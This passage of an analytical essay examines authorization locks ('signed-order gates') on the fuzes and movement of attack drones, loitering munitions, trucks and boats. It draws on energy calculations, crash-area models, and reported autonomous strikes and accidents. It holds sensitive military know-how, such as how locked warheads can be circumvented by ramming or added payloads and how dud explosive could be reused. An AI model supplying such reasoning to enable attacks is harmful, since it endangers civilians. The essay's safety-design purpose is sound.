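| 200-tonne bomber at 900 km/h | 6.3 billion joules | 420 trillion joules (100 kilotons of TNT) | about 67,000 |

The 200 kg attack drone flies at 185 km/h, or 51.4 m/s, so its kinetic energy is ½ × 200 × 51.4², or about 264,000 joules. That equals the energy in 63 grams of TNT, compared with 50 kg in the warhead. The truck moves at about a quarter of the drone's speed but weighs a hundred times as much, so it has seven times the kinetic energy. That is still less than the energy in half a kilogram of TNT, yet a truck can kill many people in a crowd, which suggests that energy is a poor guide to the number of victims.

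### Fuel and batteries

A warhead gate also has no effect on the vehicle's fuel. Petrol, diesel and jet fuel release roughly 43 million joules per kilogram when they burn, about ten times as much as TNT. An explosive has to contain its own oxygen, while fuel takes oxygen from the air.

If the attack drone arrives with 10 kg of petrol in its tank, the petrol holds about 430 million joules, twice as much as the warhead. A truck's 200 litres of diesel hold about 7 billion joules, nearly 4,000 times the truck's kinetic energy. A bomber's 100 tonnes of fuel hold about 4.3 trillion joules, far more than the bomber's kinetic energy but 1 percent of the energy of its bomb.

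The petrol is still much less dangerous than the warhead. A high explosive releases its energy in well under a thousandth of a second and drives out a blast wave and fragments. A fuel fire needs air, burns for seconds or minutes, and may not start at all. People can often move away from it, but those inside a burning building may be trapped.

Electric drones store less energy, but the amount is still large compared with their kinetic energy. The Phantom 3 battery in the ASSURE tests weighed about 365 grams. At a typical 0.7 million joules per kilogram, it would store about 250,000 joules when full, almost as much as the kinetic energy of the 200 kg attack drone, although the attack drone is clearly more dangerous to someone in its path. A damaged battery can catch fire, and Arterburn and colleagues found that a battery that comes loose can injure someone more severely than the whole drone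 at the same kinetic energy, because it is dense and rigid. They recommended that the FAA set standards for battery latches.

### The area a crash affects

Energy is a poor measure of harm partly because hitting a person with more energy than it takes to kill them does no additional harm. When a heavy drone hits somebody directly, most of its energy goes into the ground or its own wreckage. The number of victims depends on how large an area the energy reaches with enough force to kill.

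Drone regulators call this the critical area. It is part of SORA, a risk assessment method from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. Multiplying the critical area by the number of people per square metre gives a rough estimate of how many people a crash would kill. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, explains in a guideline that SORA models a fixed-wing crash because it affects a larger area than other crashes, making the estimate more cautious.

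Simple geometry shows where the area comes from. An aircraft coming down at an angle θ to the ground can hit a standing person before it lands, and the wreck may then slide. The strip it sweeps has an area of roughly

A = w × (h/tan θ + s),

where w is the wingspan plus the width of a person, h is a person's height and s is the length of the slide. Suppose the attack drone has a 2.5-metre wingspan, comes down at 35° and slides for 50 metres. With w at 3 metres and h at 1.8, the area is 3 × (2.6 + 50), or about 160 square metres, the size of a volleyball court. The full SORA model is more detailed, and a wall or a ditch could end the slide much sooner.

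If the warhead explodes and its blast and fragments can kill people in the open up to 50 metres away, the danger area is about 7,850 square metres, slightly more than a football pitch. The real distance depends on the warhead and on what stands in the way. At 50 metres, the explosion affects about 50 times as much ground as the crash, although the warhead has 800 times the energy. In a place with 5,000 people per square kilometre, all outdoors, the crash area would contain on average fewer than one person and the blast area about 40.

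Much of the gap between 50 and 800 comes from the way a blast spreads. The distance at which its pressure falls to a given level grows only with the cube root of the mass of the explosive, so eight times the explosive doubles the distance and quadruples the area. The crash concentrates its energy in a narrow strip.

SORA also sorts flights into ground-risk classes, which come close to measuring residual harm. The table in CAA Norway's *Select intrinsic Ground Risk Class* uses the drone's size and speed and the number of people below, with no entry for a warhead. Over an area with just under 5,000 people per square kilometre, the 1 kg drone would be in class 5 if it is no more than a metre across. The attack drone would be in class 7 because of its speed. Above 50,000 people per square kilometre, the attack drone is outside the method, even with no explosive on board.

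But SORA is a method for assessing accidents. A commenter on the guideline pointed out that a drone that drops straight down when its engines stop could also fly into the ground under control, at a shallow angle, and affect a far bigger area. EASA partly accepted the comment, which matters more when the crash is deliberate. Average population density is a fair basis for estimating where a broken drone will land, but someone who steers one at people can choose a crowded place. The figure of fewer than one person is therefore too low for an attack on a crowd, as is the figure of 40 for the explosion.

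### What a locked warhead leaves behind

Locking the warhead removes nearly all the harm the bomber can do. A 100-kiloton explosion can wreck ordinary houses about three kilometres away, or across some 28 square kilometres. That is more than 500 times the area affected by a crash if the wreckage and burning fuel covered five hectares. Permissive action links rely on this difference, although a crash could still be a disaster for the people underneath.

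For the large attack drone, locking the warhead removes most of the harm, but less than the energy figures suggest. The crash has about 0.1 percent of the warhead's energy but, on the assumptions above, affects about 2 percent of the area the warhead would. The lock also does little for anyone the drone hits directly. The drone hits with 260,000 joules, nearly 8,000 times the FAA's Category 3 limit, and no plausible amount of bending or breaking would make that survivable. The lock protects the people nearby and whatever a blast would have destroyed. All of this assumes that neither the impact nor a fire sets off the charge.

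Locking the warhead of a smaller munition does less to reduce harm when the target is one person. A 3 kg loitering munition diving at 40 m/s has 2,400 joules of kinetic energy, almost nine times as much as the Phantom 3 that fractured a skull. Locking its fuze would make it much less dangerous to bystanders and make a near miss easier to survive, but a direct hit on the head could well be fatal.

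A warhead lock does not reduce the harm that the truck or the 1 kg drone can do, but the truck has about 17,000 times the drone's kinetic energy. The lock removes almost all of the bomber's potential harm, yet the bomber could still do more damage in a crash than either of them. A designer therefore needs to know how much harm remains as well as the share that the lock removes.

The amount also affects which movement gate would help. A light drone can stay within the FAA's injury limits at a useful speed, as the Phantom 3 figures show. A 20-tonne truck would have to travel at about 6 centimetres per second to have no more than 34 joules of kinetic energy, and even then it could crush someone against a wall. No practical speed limit makes a collision with a truck safe, so the truck's gate has to control whether it may start and where it may go.

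## Loitering munitions and one-way attack drones in use

A truck used as a weapon does its harm by moving, so the signed order has to control its movement. Loitering munitions and one-way attack drones fly into the target and explode there, so a designer can require a signed order for the flight, the fuze, or both. Whether requiring one for the fuze alone is enough depends partly on when a person last makes a decision during the attack.

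### An attack step by step

*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) quotes at length an account by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) of how its Harop loitering munition attacks. Before launch, the crew program a holding area into the munition. It flies there without a pilot and circles, sending back video. The operator searches the video, directs one munition toward a promising spot and selects a target. The munition then locks on, meaning its software keeps the target in view and steers by it. It dives, and the warhead explodes on impact. If something changes on the ground, the operator can call off the dive and attack again with the same munition.

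Drone 14, the bomber from the first section, opens a latch to release its bomb and then flies home. The bomb can't hit anyone until the latch opens, so the latch is an obvious place for a gate. The Harop has no latch because its warhead is built into its body. Bode and Watts cite the philosopher Grégoire Chamayou, who called the drone "a projectile-carrying machine", and add that a loitering munition is closer to the projectile itself.

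The decision to dive therefore serves the same function as releasing a bomb. It commits the weapon to a target, and IAI's account mentions no separate command to the fuze afterward. The dive has the advantage that the operator can abort it until the munition is too low to pull out, whereas a bomb cannot be recalled after release.

Some loitering munitions burst in the air above the target instead of hitting it. The fuze matters more for these munitions because the fragments do nearly all the harm.

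### The last human act

Designs differ in how long the weapon flies on after a person has last done something to it.

| Design | Example | Last human act | Time from then to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator confirms and can abort | Harop | ordering the dive, or calling it off | seconds |
| Lock-on, then automatic guidance | Ukrainian attack drones with machine vision | confirming the target | about 10 to 70 seconds |
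| No link | Harpy, when used without its data link | launch | up to nine hours |

With a Harop, the operator chooses the holding area, can redirect the munition on the way, inspects the target and orders the attack. After that, the operator can only watch and, if necessary, abort. If jamming cuts the radio link during the dive, the abort command can't get through and the attack continues, unless the makers programmed the munition to break off when it loses contact. A gate, by contrast, stays shut if no order arrives. Adding a signature to the attack command would be little extra burden for the operator, because the link has to be working at that moment anyway.

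Automatic guidance after lock-on helps drones counter jamming, which tends to be worst near the target. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukrainian drones can recognize a target from an average of 1 km in combat, up from 300 metres, and from 2 km in ideal conditions. It also reports that autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. A drone flying at 100 km/h needs no operator input while it covers that distance, which takes 11 seconds for 300 metres, 36 seconds for 1 km and 72 seconds for 2 km.

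Drones that intercept other drones work in much the same way. Hromadske's *Ukraine successfully tested an autonomous drone interceptor for Shaheds* reports that an operator picks out an incoming drone and gives the command to strike, and the interceptor then finds the drone, locks on and flies into it. The Ukrainian defence ministry says the system automates 95 percent of the process.

These short times make it hard to require several signatures. Three officers are unlikely to read and sign an order in the half-minute or so when a target is in view and the link still works. They would have to sign before anyone had seen the particular vehicle that the drone will hit, so their order would have to name a type of target and an area. The operator could add a signature at lock-on, but even that may mean little if the operator is busy. The Polish manufacturer WB Group says one person can control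 up to ten of its Warmate munitions at once in a coordinated attack, and Bode and Watts warn that supervising such a group could overload an operator who has little time to judge each target.

The Harpy, which IAI developed for the Israeli military in the 1980s and 1990s, originally had no data link. It weighs about 130 kg, can stay up for nine hours and hunts air-defence radars. The crew choose an area and the radio frequencies to listen for. If the Harpy detects a matching radar, it can home in and destroy it without human approval. If the radar goes quiet, the Harpy can break off and resume circling. Without a link, only the radar's own crew can abort the attack, by switching off the radar. IAI added a data link in the early 2000s, and outsiders don't know whether any army has used the Harpy without supervision.

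The Shahed-136, an Iranian one-way attack drone that weighs about 200 kg, also needs no link, but its crew decide much more in advance than a Harpy's crew, who choose only a kind of object and a region that may contain several or none. The Shahed's crew choose the exact point of impact by entering the coordinates of a fixed target before launch. The drone can't hit anything that moves, though it may be able to receive new coordinates on the way.

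In both cases the signed order has to be on board before takeoff, so a gate on the motor and a gate on the fuze would both depend on that one order. The fuze gate could still add a check by staying locked until the drone's clock and position matched the time and area in the order, but it couldn't require a second approval from a person.

### What the makers' brochures show

Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions to study how much control people keep over them. The weapons came from companies in ten states, including eight from Israel, four from the United States and two each from China, Russia, Taiwan and Turkey. At least 16 states had acquired one or more of them. Bode and Watts drew on brochures, promotional videos, ministry press releases, trade journalism, earlier catalogues and open-source investigators on social media, and used material published by manufacturers and ministries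 where they could.

All 24 munitions appeared to have some ability to navigate on their own. Manufacturers presented most of them as requiring an operator to choose or confirm the target, and a majority had an advertised or reported abort function. At least eight seemed to have software that recognizes targets or other objects. Bode and Watts concluded that direct human approval of each target was a widely accepted principle, but that the munitions appeared to have a latent ability to find and strike targets without that approval.

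Manufacturers' brochures are weak evidence of how a weapon is used in war. They don't include the rules an army gives its operators, and a company may exaggerate a weapon's autonomy to customers and play it down under United Nations scrutiny. The Turkish manufacturer STM seems to have done something like this with its Kargu-2, a 7 kg quadcopter. It used to advertise "both autonomous and manual modes". In 2021, a UN panel of experts suggested that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2 in 2020, without a data link to an operator, to attack retreating fighters. STM later wrote that the "precision strike mission is fully performed by the operator". The new wording doesn't show whether STM changed the software.

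The UN passage isn't conclusive either. It is one paragraph in a report of more than 500 pages, and it attributes the attacks to uncrewed combat aircraft "or" autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, so a reader can't tell which weapon carried out which attack.

The catalogue also has no heading for the fuze's safeguards or for how a munition checks that a command is genuine, and both matter for a signed-order gate. Its headings cover range, launch method, sensors, type of warhead, target recognition and the operator's role. Two munitions may both have an "abort function" even though one only turns away and the other also disarms its warhead, and it is possible that neither can distinguish its owner's abort command from an enemy's.

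### What has changed since 2023

When Bode and Watts finished their work in April 2023, they could find references to artificial intelligence for only two of the 24 munitions, the Kargu-2 and the Russian Lancet-3. The latent ability they described has since become much cheaper, and Russia and Ukraine have both started to use it.

CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports on the V2U, a Russian attack drone. Ukrainian technicians who took it apart found none of the parts an operator would need to control it, but did find a computer powerful enough to run recognition software. In use, V2Us have flown through jamming, picked their own targets and coordinated in groups using markings painted on the aircraft. A drone with no receiver can't have an abort function or accept a signed order in flight.

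The number of weapons has grown too. Bode and Watts cite an estimate that the number of states producing loitering munitions rose from 10 in 2017 to almost 24 in mid-2022. They left the Shahed-136 out of their catalogue, partly because it may not count as a loitering munition, but noted that Russia had reportedly ordered at least 2,400 of them from Iran. The Ukrainian air force counted more than 800 Russian attack drones and decoys in one night in September 2025, equal to a third of that order.

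One-way attack drones are also getting faster. According to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator*, jet-powered versions of the Russian Geran-4 reach 500 to 600 km/h, about three times the speed of the 200 kg drone in the previous section. At those speeds, an aircraft banking at 45° needs 2 to 2.8 km to turn away from a long wall, compared with 255 metres at 180 km/h, so a gate on the steering would have to block the attack much earlier.

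### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone killed three people near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The New York Times reported on 24 August that no person had been steering it, and most other accounts rely on that report.

The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing aircraft that looks like a large model aeroplane. According to *NYT* (2026), a summary by the independent Russian outlet Meduza, operators programmed it to fly to the petrol station, where its software was to choose the exact target. Ukrainian specialists said the software could recognize propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get round a building beside the station and exploded nearby, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48.

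The evidence that nobody was in control is circumstantial but fairly strong. The drones had cameras but no antennas. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. A drone steered through an optical fibre would also have no antenna and transmit nothing, but investigators who took the wreckage apart would presumably have noticed the fibre. They found a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars, containing code that listed the kinds of objects to attack and unencrypted images of the terrain.

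It is less clear which drone some of this evidence came from. Meduza writes that the unencrypted computer was in the drone that struck the city, while The Insider mentions Jetson computers in the wreckage of other drones. The reporters photographed the computers in two drones that had failed to explode, and the article doesn't show the wreckage of the one that killed people. All the technical findings also come from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an interest in the case. The missing antennas are harder to misread than the code, so there is stronger evidence that the drone had no operator than there is of exactly what its software was looking for.

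The accounts also differ on how the three people died. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that the drone hit a wall and exploded, scattering fragments. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian agency story, reports that the drone crashed into a wall and its remains killed the three, and does not mention an explosion. The difference affects whether a fuze gate could have saved them. If the explosion killed them, a drone with a locked fuze would probably have broken up against the wall and left them alive, but the lock would have made no difference if the wreckage killed them. Most of the accounts describe an explosion, and the Norwegian story may be a shortened version of the same events.

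No gate would have stopped this attack, because the Russian unit that launched the drone would have signed the order. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". A signed order would have had the same limitation. It could have named the petrol station and propane tanks, and a 200-metre square would probably have included the building the drone hit.

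### The test near Bakhmut

The other case is older but became public only in June 2026, when New Scientist reported remarks by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, at a press event. He said that around the middle of 2024, ten quadcopters with a "Terminator mode" flew to the front near Bakhmut and attacked whatever their software identified as a target. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said. Castellanos-Jankiewicz puts the number of soldiers killed at two or more.

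Nearly everything known about the test comes from this one man, whose company sells drones. ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026), a German report, presents the test as a manufacturer's claim, while Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* treats it as fact. The drones sent back no video, so any count of the dead must have come from another source. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to, because it officially maintains that it doesn't field weapons that select and attack targets without a person. Meduza, however, reports that Ukraine is testing systems in Crimea that choose their own targets.

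The reports also don't make clear what the last human act was. In AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, Kokhanovskyy says there was no connection to the drones, which would make launch the last act. According to Small Wars Journal, the drones cut their communications link, so they may have had one for part of the flight. If so, an officer could have sent a signed order once the drones reached the front, with fresh information about who was there. Otherwise, the order could only have reflected what the unit knew before takeoff.

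An order for this test could have restricted the area and the time, and the gate could have enforced both. The gate couldn't have enforced a "soldiers only" rule, because that requires recognizing people, and the recognition software is the part of the drone that most needs checking.

### The case for locking the fuze

The best argument for a warhead gate on these weapons is that it turns an unauthorized attack into a crash. If someone steals a loitering munition, a crew launches one against orders, or faulty software sends one at the wrong target outside the permitted area, the munition still dives and hits, but the fuze stays safe without a valid order. A crash of the 200 kg drone in the previous section would affect about a fiftieth of the ground that its explosion would.

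Locking the fuze also removes most of the weapon's military value. An anti-tank munition needs its shaped charge to get through armour, and a 10 kg airframe alone would only dent a tank. A thief who wants to fight an army therefore has little reason to steal a munition with a locked fuze.

A fuze gate is also simpler than a gate on the steering and can stop an attack much later, which matters more as drones get faster. An army that can fit only one gate to a large one-way attack drone should probably put it on the fuze.

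The main practical objection is that if the order has to arrive during the flight, an enemy who jams the radio will make authorized munitions crash too. An order is harder to block than a pilot's continuous video, because it is one short message that a transmitter can repeat many times. Still, units that have moved to automatic guidance because of jamming won't want to depend on the radio again, and a V2U has no radio to receive the message. These units will load the order before launch. The fuze gate then protects against theft from a depot or an unauthorized launch, but after takeoff it can check only the time and place in the order. Checking the place requires the munition's position, which most of these munitions get from satellite signals that an enemy can jam or imitate.

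The crash itself is harder to guard against, because it can still damage a radar antenna or a parked aircraft and may kill a person. The lock would hinder a thief who wants to murder one politician at an outdoor rally less than one who wants to destroy a column of armour. Higher speeds make the crash more dangerous, since a Geran-4 at 500 to 600 km/h would hit with 7 to 11 times the energy of a drone of the same weight at 185 km/h.

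The lock also has no effect on an airframe that flies without its warhead. The Israeli firm Rafael lets users of its Spike Firefly, a small munition for fighting in cities, replace the warhead with a second battery, which doubles its flight time from 15 to 30 minutes. This is sensible for scouting, but it also means the munition can search and dive with no fuze on board, so a gate in the warhead module would not affect the flight.

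On balance, requiring a signed order to arm the fuze is worthwhile on any munition whose warhead does far more damage than its impact, but it is a poor substitute for control over the dive. For a design like the Harop, where an operator confirms the attack, one signed order could cover both the dive and the arming of the fuze, with the fuze lock as the second barrier.

### The warhead on the ground

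A fuze that does not fire leaves a live explosive charge at the crash site. Meduza reported that some of the Russian drones in the Zaporizhzhia attacks failed to detonate and stayed largely intact, and a locked munition that came down gently would be in much the same condition. If a hundred drones with 50 kg warheads crashed this way, someone would have to find and remove five tonnes of explosive.

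A munition that never received its order should be safer to handle than an ordinary dud. A dud's fuze may have armed and then failed, so a knock or leftover charge in a capacitor could set it off. In the locked munition, the barrier is still in place or the firing circuit was never charged. But a disposal team can't tell from a bent fuselage which kind it has, and the crash may have broken the safe-and-arm device. Burning fuel or a burning battery can also set off the explosive, even if the fuze doesn't fire. The team has to treat every wreck as dangerous, and children who find one won't know about the danger.

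Other people who find the munition may want its explosive. With a new detonator, 50 kg of it makes a bomb that needs no signed order. The electronics are valuable too, as the unencrypted computer from Zaporizhzhia showed. The munition holds only the public key, so whoever captures it can't use it to sign new orders.

Designers can reduce the danger by making the fuze disable itself permanently after a crash, much as the weak link does in a nuclear weapon, but the explosive remains. The usual way to get rid of both is self-destruction, in which a munition that finds no target blows itself up. Because self-destruction is a detonation, a strict gate would block it when there is no valid order. The designer must either accept unexploded warheads or give the fuze an exception that fires without a signature, which an attacker could try to trigger over a crowd. A narrower exception would allow self-destruction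 only above empty ground or water chosen before launch, but the munition would have to be able to get there.

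## Vehicles that ram or carry added payloads: the record

A loitering munition with a locked fuze can still hit its target. Several armed forces now buy drones that only ram their targets, so there is some evidence of how useful such a vehicle can be.

### Drones sold to ram other drones

The American arms company Anduril makes a quadcopter called the Anvil, which waits in a box on the ground until sensors find an intruding drone. It then rams the drone (Demarest, 2023). In 2023, Anduril added the Anvil-M, which carries an explosive munition and a fire-control module (Demarest, 2023). According to Anduril (2023), the module arms and detonates the munition.

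Comparing the Anvil with the Anvil-M is close to an experiment on warhead gates. If a gate in the Anvil-M's fire-control module stays shut, the explosive doesn't go off, and the drone is more or less an Anvil, which the US military has tested and found effective. Stewart reports in *Falcon Peak highlights need to counter UAS threat* that an Anvil knocked down a drone over Florida in September 2025. Marine Corps Systems Command's *PM GBAD successfully demonstrates kinetic interceptor capability* (2026) describes a test at Yuma, Arizona, on 10 March 2026 in which Anvils destroyed several small drones. The Marines plan to have the defence system that includes the Anvil at 34 bases by 2033. Binnie (2026) reports in *US approves Anduril C-UAS sale to Kuwait* that the State Department approved a $1.98 billion sale in June 2026 that also includes Anvils.

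The accounts of the tests come from the armed services that ran them and don't give the number of attempts or misses. They are good evidence that a collision can bring down a small drone, but they don't show how reliably.

A more independent account exists for the Bumblebee V2, a quadcopter from Perennial Autonomy. A US military task force agreed in January 2026 to buy $5.2 million worth (Scher, 2026, *JIATF-401 acquires advanced kinetic counter-drone system to enhance warfighter lethality*). A Janes reporter watched Army Rangers fly it in Georgia that July (*Bumblebee V2 UAS incorporates upgrades for air-to-air intercepts*, 2026). Bumblebees forced target drones down, but in a handful of cases they flew close and missed before eventually hitting. One locked onto a target at low altitude and then lost it. An operator said the recognition software has trouble picking out a drone against trees.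 The task force's senior enlisted adviser said the technology was "definitely not there yet".

Scher writes that a collision leaves both aircraft unable to fly, but Janes reports that Bumblebee interceptors hit a target and returned to their launch point. If an interceptor can survive a collision, its signed order should state how many attacks it may make, just as drone 14's order permitted one release.

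The first version of the Bumblebee was used mainly for reconnaissance and one-way attacks, and US forces deployed it in the war against Iran. The newer version weighs up to 9 kg, 50% more than the heaviest object in the ASSURE crash tests. Its software searches for drones, but the airframe would hit a person just as hard. In May 2026, Joint Interagency Task Force 401 signed a contract with Perennial Autonomy worth up to $500 million. The War Department's *Joint Interagency Task Force 401 Awards $500 Million Counter-UAS Contract* lists Bumblebees alongside another interceptor and a strike drone, and states that service members decide whether to use lethal force.

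The Marine Corps calls the Anvil a "kinetic" interceptor, while a Pentagon photo caption in DefenseScoop's *Flyaway Kit (FAK)* calls it "non-kinetic". The caption may be a mistake, but if its label were applied, a rule that required signed orders only for kinetic weapons could leave out an aircraft that works by collision.

Other armies are adopting the method. India's army added collision drones to its defences in October 2026, according to *印度探索空中拦截无人机有何优势 物理碰撞新解法* (2026), from the Chinese news site 中华网. RT en Español's *Dron interceptor ruso embiste y destruye un dron ucraniano en el frente* (2026) presents Russian defence ministry video of the Lis-2 interceptor ramming Ukrainian drones. RT is Russian state media and the ministry chose the footage, so the video is weak evidence of how well the Lis-2 works.

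### Missiles and bombs without explosives

The R9X is a version of the Hellfire, a missile that US drones fire at ground targets. It has six metal blades in place of an explosive warhead. Bellingcat's *The Telltale Traces of the US Military’s New ‘Bladed’ Missile* (2021), an investigation based largely on photographs of wreckage, counted 11 confirmed uses. As far as Bellingcat could tell, the targets were all people in unarmoured vehicles. The missile weighs 49 kg. At an assumed impact speed of 300 m/s, it has 2.2 million joules of kinetic energy, slightly more than a 20-tonne truck at 50 km/h.

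The US government says very little about the R9X, so the evidence varies from strike to strike. On 23 February 2025, an airstrike in Syria killed Muhammed Yusuf Ziya Talay, a senior leader of an al-Qaeda affiliate. The statement from CENTCOM (2025), the US military command for the Middle East, doesn't name the weapon, but The Aviationist's *Hellfire R-9X ‘Ninja’ Missile Airstrike Shown in Newly Released Footage* (2025) gives strong evidence that it was an R9X. It reports that the missile's model number was legible on the wreckage and that the blades had left a star-shaped pattern on the vehicle.

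The evidence that an R9X missile was used is weaker for the 2022 Kabul strike that killed al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri. Agence France-Presse's *Did US use secret ‘ninja’ missile to kill al-Qaeda leader Zawahiri?* points to the R9X because pictures of the house showed no sign of an explosion, but Bellingcat warns that other munitions with small or inert warheads can leave similar damage.

Air forces have also dropped guided bombs filled with concrete. Myers (1999), citing American officials in *Something New in the Iraqi Conflict*, reported that American jets were using 2,000-pound (900 kg) laser-guided concrete bombs against military targets near populated parts of Iraq. A retired Air Force general told CBS News' *New Weapon Vs. Iraq* that the bombs make "a very big hole" but have no blast effect. France used 300 kg versions in Libya in 2011, usually against armoured vehicles and truck-mounted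 rocket launchers, according to StrategyPage's *Concrete Bombs Return In Libya* (2011), which relays other reports.

The R9X and the concrete bomb have no explosive, so a fuze gate can't control them. A gate on the aircraft's release mechanism would still control both, as it does for drone 14. The Anvil, like the Harop, has no release mechanism.

### Aircraft as weapons

On 11 September 2001, nineteen al-Qaeda hijackers took over four American airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon. The fourth crashed in a Pennsylvania field after the passengers fought back. These are the deadliest and best-documented attacks by collision. They killed nearly 3,000 people, and investigators reconstructed them from radar, recordings, video and wreckage.

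Each of the airliners that hit the towers carried about 10,000 US gallons (38,000 litres) of fuel, which held several hundred times as much energy as the aircraft's motion. The US standards institute, NIST, concluded that the impacts cut columns and knocked fireproofing off the steel, and that the fires then weakened the structure until it collapsed. Most people above the impact floors had no way out.

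All four flights hijacked on September 11, 2001 had taken off with normal clearance. Under a signed-order scheme, the start gate would have opened for a valid order, and only a gate that kept comparing the route with the order could have stopped the attacks. Regulators instead required stronger cockpit doors, which control who can reach the steering. In March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner used such a door to lock the captain out and flew the plane into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. A gate that lets one authorized person steer anywhere has the same weakness.

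Pilots have also rammed aircraft when their weapons failed or ran out. In the Second World War, Soviet pilots repeatedly rammed German aircraft, a tactic known as *taran*, and many did so after running out of ammunition. RT en Español's *Nadie en el mundo lo ha hecho* (2026) reports that an Iranian pilot flew a fighter into a drone after a missile failed, though this account also comes from Russian state media. The Soviet cases are the closest precedent for someone who finds a warhead locked and decides to ram with the vehicle instead.

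### Why a warhead gate misses an added payload

A warhead gate controls whether a command reaches the original fuze. An added payload has its own trigger, which is not connected to the gate, so even a flawless signature check has no effect on whether that payload explodes.

A gate on movement has a better chance, because the payload has to travel. It might even detect the extra weight, since a hovering drone needs thrust equal to its weight. Adding half a kilogram to a 2 kg drone raises that thrust by a quarter. A gate could measure the increase and keep a camera drone from climbing with an unexplained load. The check would be much less useful on a delivery drone or a cargo truck, which carries a different load on every trip.

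Nobody disputes that adding explosives can turn a commercial drone into a weapon, because the practice is so common in Ukraine. The table gives examples involving other vehicles, and one example from outside a declared war.

| Date and place | Vehicle | Outcome | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017, off Yemen | boat loaded with explosives | hit a Saudi frigate and killed two sailors | video shows the explosion; a US admiral said the boat was remotely controlled, but the Houthis claimed a missile strike |
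| June 2021, Jammu air base, India | small drones | dropped two bombs, causing two minor injuries | Indian officials described the attack, but investigators recovered no drone |
| June 2023, near Marinka, Ukraine | old Soviet tank with nobody aboard | exploded before reaching the Ukrainian line | Russian video shows the explosion; the size of the load is a Russian claim |
| April 2024, Yelabuga, Russia | light aircraft converted to fly without a pilot | hit a hostel near a drone factory and injured about a dozen people | several videos, and Russian officials confirmed the attack |

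Requiring a signed order to fire the tank's gun would have had no effect on the explosives inside. The light aircraft originally had no weapon. The Jammu attack was the first of its kind on an Indian military base, according to RNA Media's *Indian Army Seeks Drone Interceptors From Indian Vendors* (2026), and it led the army to look for interceptors.

Ukraine's sea drones are a less clear case. Reuters describes them as resembling speedboats without seats, mostly remote-controlled and costing close to $250,000 each. They can carry weapons, explosives or surveillance equipment. A builder who installs the explosive can also put it behind a gate, but if someone later loads explosives into a boat supplied for surveillance, the boat's original controls may not be connected to them. A boat can carry far more than a small drone, and the load is easier to hide.

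### Payload kits

Armies are also making it easier to attach weapons to general-purpose drones. The US Army is developing a standardized kit for this, and its snap-together warheads are meant to fit different small drones. Such a kit needs a payload interface, which is a standard way to fasten a load to the vehicle and pass power and commands between them.

The interface is a useful place for a gate. A gate on the drone's side of the connection stays in place when a unit swaps warheads, so one gate could control every official payload that depends on the drone for its arming command.

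The gate could not control a payload that is mounted on the bracket but doesn't use the electrical connection. The standard bracket also lets more drones carry a weapon securely, including those a unit bought for scouting. An army that adopts such a kit should therefore consider a movement gate even for drones it doesn't plan to arm.

### Accidents

The US Navy had two accidents with autonomous boats in the summer of 2025. In the first, a support boat was towing a BlackSea Technologies drone boat when the drone boat suddenly accelerated, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers pulled out the captain, who declined medical attention.

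Weeks later, in July, a drone boat stalled during a test off California. While officials tried to fix the software, another drone boat hit its side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. One boat came from BlackSea and the other from a competitor, Saronic. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) adds that the moving boat hit a wave just before it rode up onto the other.

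There is better evidence for what happened than for why. Reuters obtained video of the collision and checked it against two sources, the coastline and the markings on a boat. Four people described the towing accident. One anonymous source blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment.

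A gate on the engine, if separate from the software that failed, might well have prevented the towing accident, because no one needs to order a boat under tow to move under its own power. It would probably not have prevented the July collision, because the moving boat was in a test and would have had a valid order. That boat needed working collision avoidance. The stalled boat also illustrates a risk of movement gates, since one that cuts the engine when an order expires can leave the boat drifting in the path of others.

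The other accident happened in Los Angeles on 9 January 2025, during the Palisades wildfire. A man launched a small drone from the top of a parking garage to look at the damage, flew it at least 2.5 km and lost sight of it. The drone then hit a Super Scooper, a firefighting aircraft that drops water, with two people on board. The collision made a hole of about 8 by 15 cm in the left wing, according to the Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025). The crew landed safely, and NBC Los Angeles reports that the authorities found no evidence that the man meant to hit the aircraft.

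AIN's *Drone Pilot Who Crashed LA Fire Bomber Sentenced* (2025) identifies the drone as a DJI Mini 3 Pro. With its standard battery, this model weighs about 249 grams, just under the 250 grams at which the FAA starts to require injury tests for flights over people. The collision took a firefighting plane out of service during a major fire. *Firefighting Super Scooper plane remains grounded after drone crash* (Dyos, 2025) gives the plane's value as $30 million. Courthouse News reports that the plane was grounded for four days and that a judge ordered the pilot to pay $147,000 for its repairs and rental.

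The plea agreement documents this case well, but there is little public analysis of how dangerous the damage was. RecallCheck's *Bombardier Inc., Canadair CL-215-6B11* reproduces the federal accident record, which lists minor damage and no injuries. The investigators don't plan to publish a report.

### What the cases can prove

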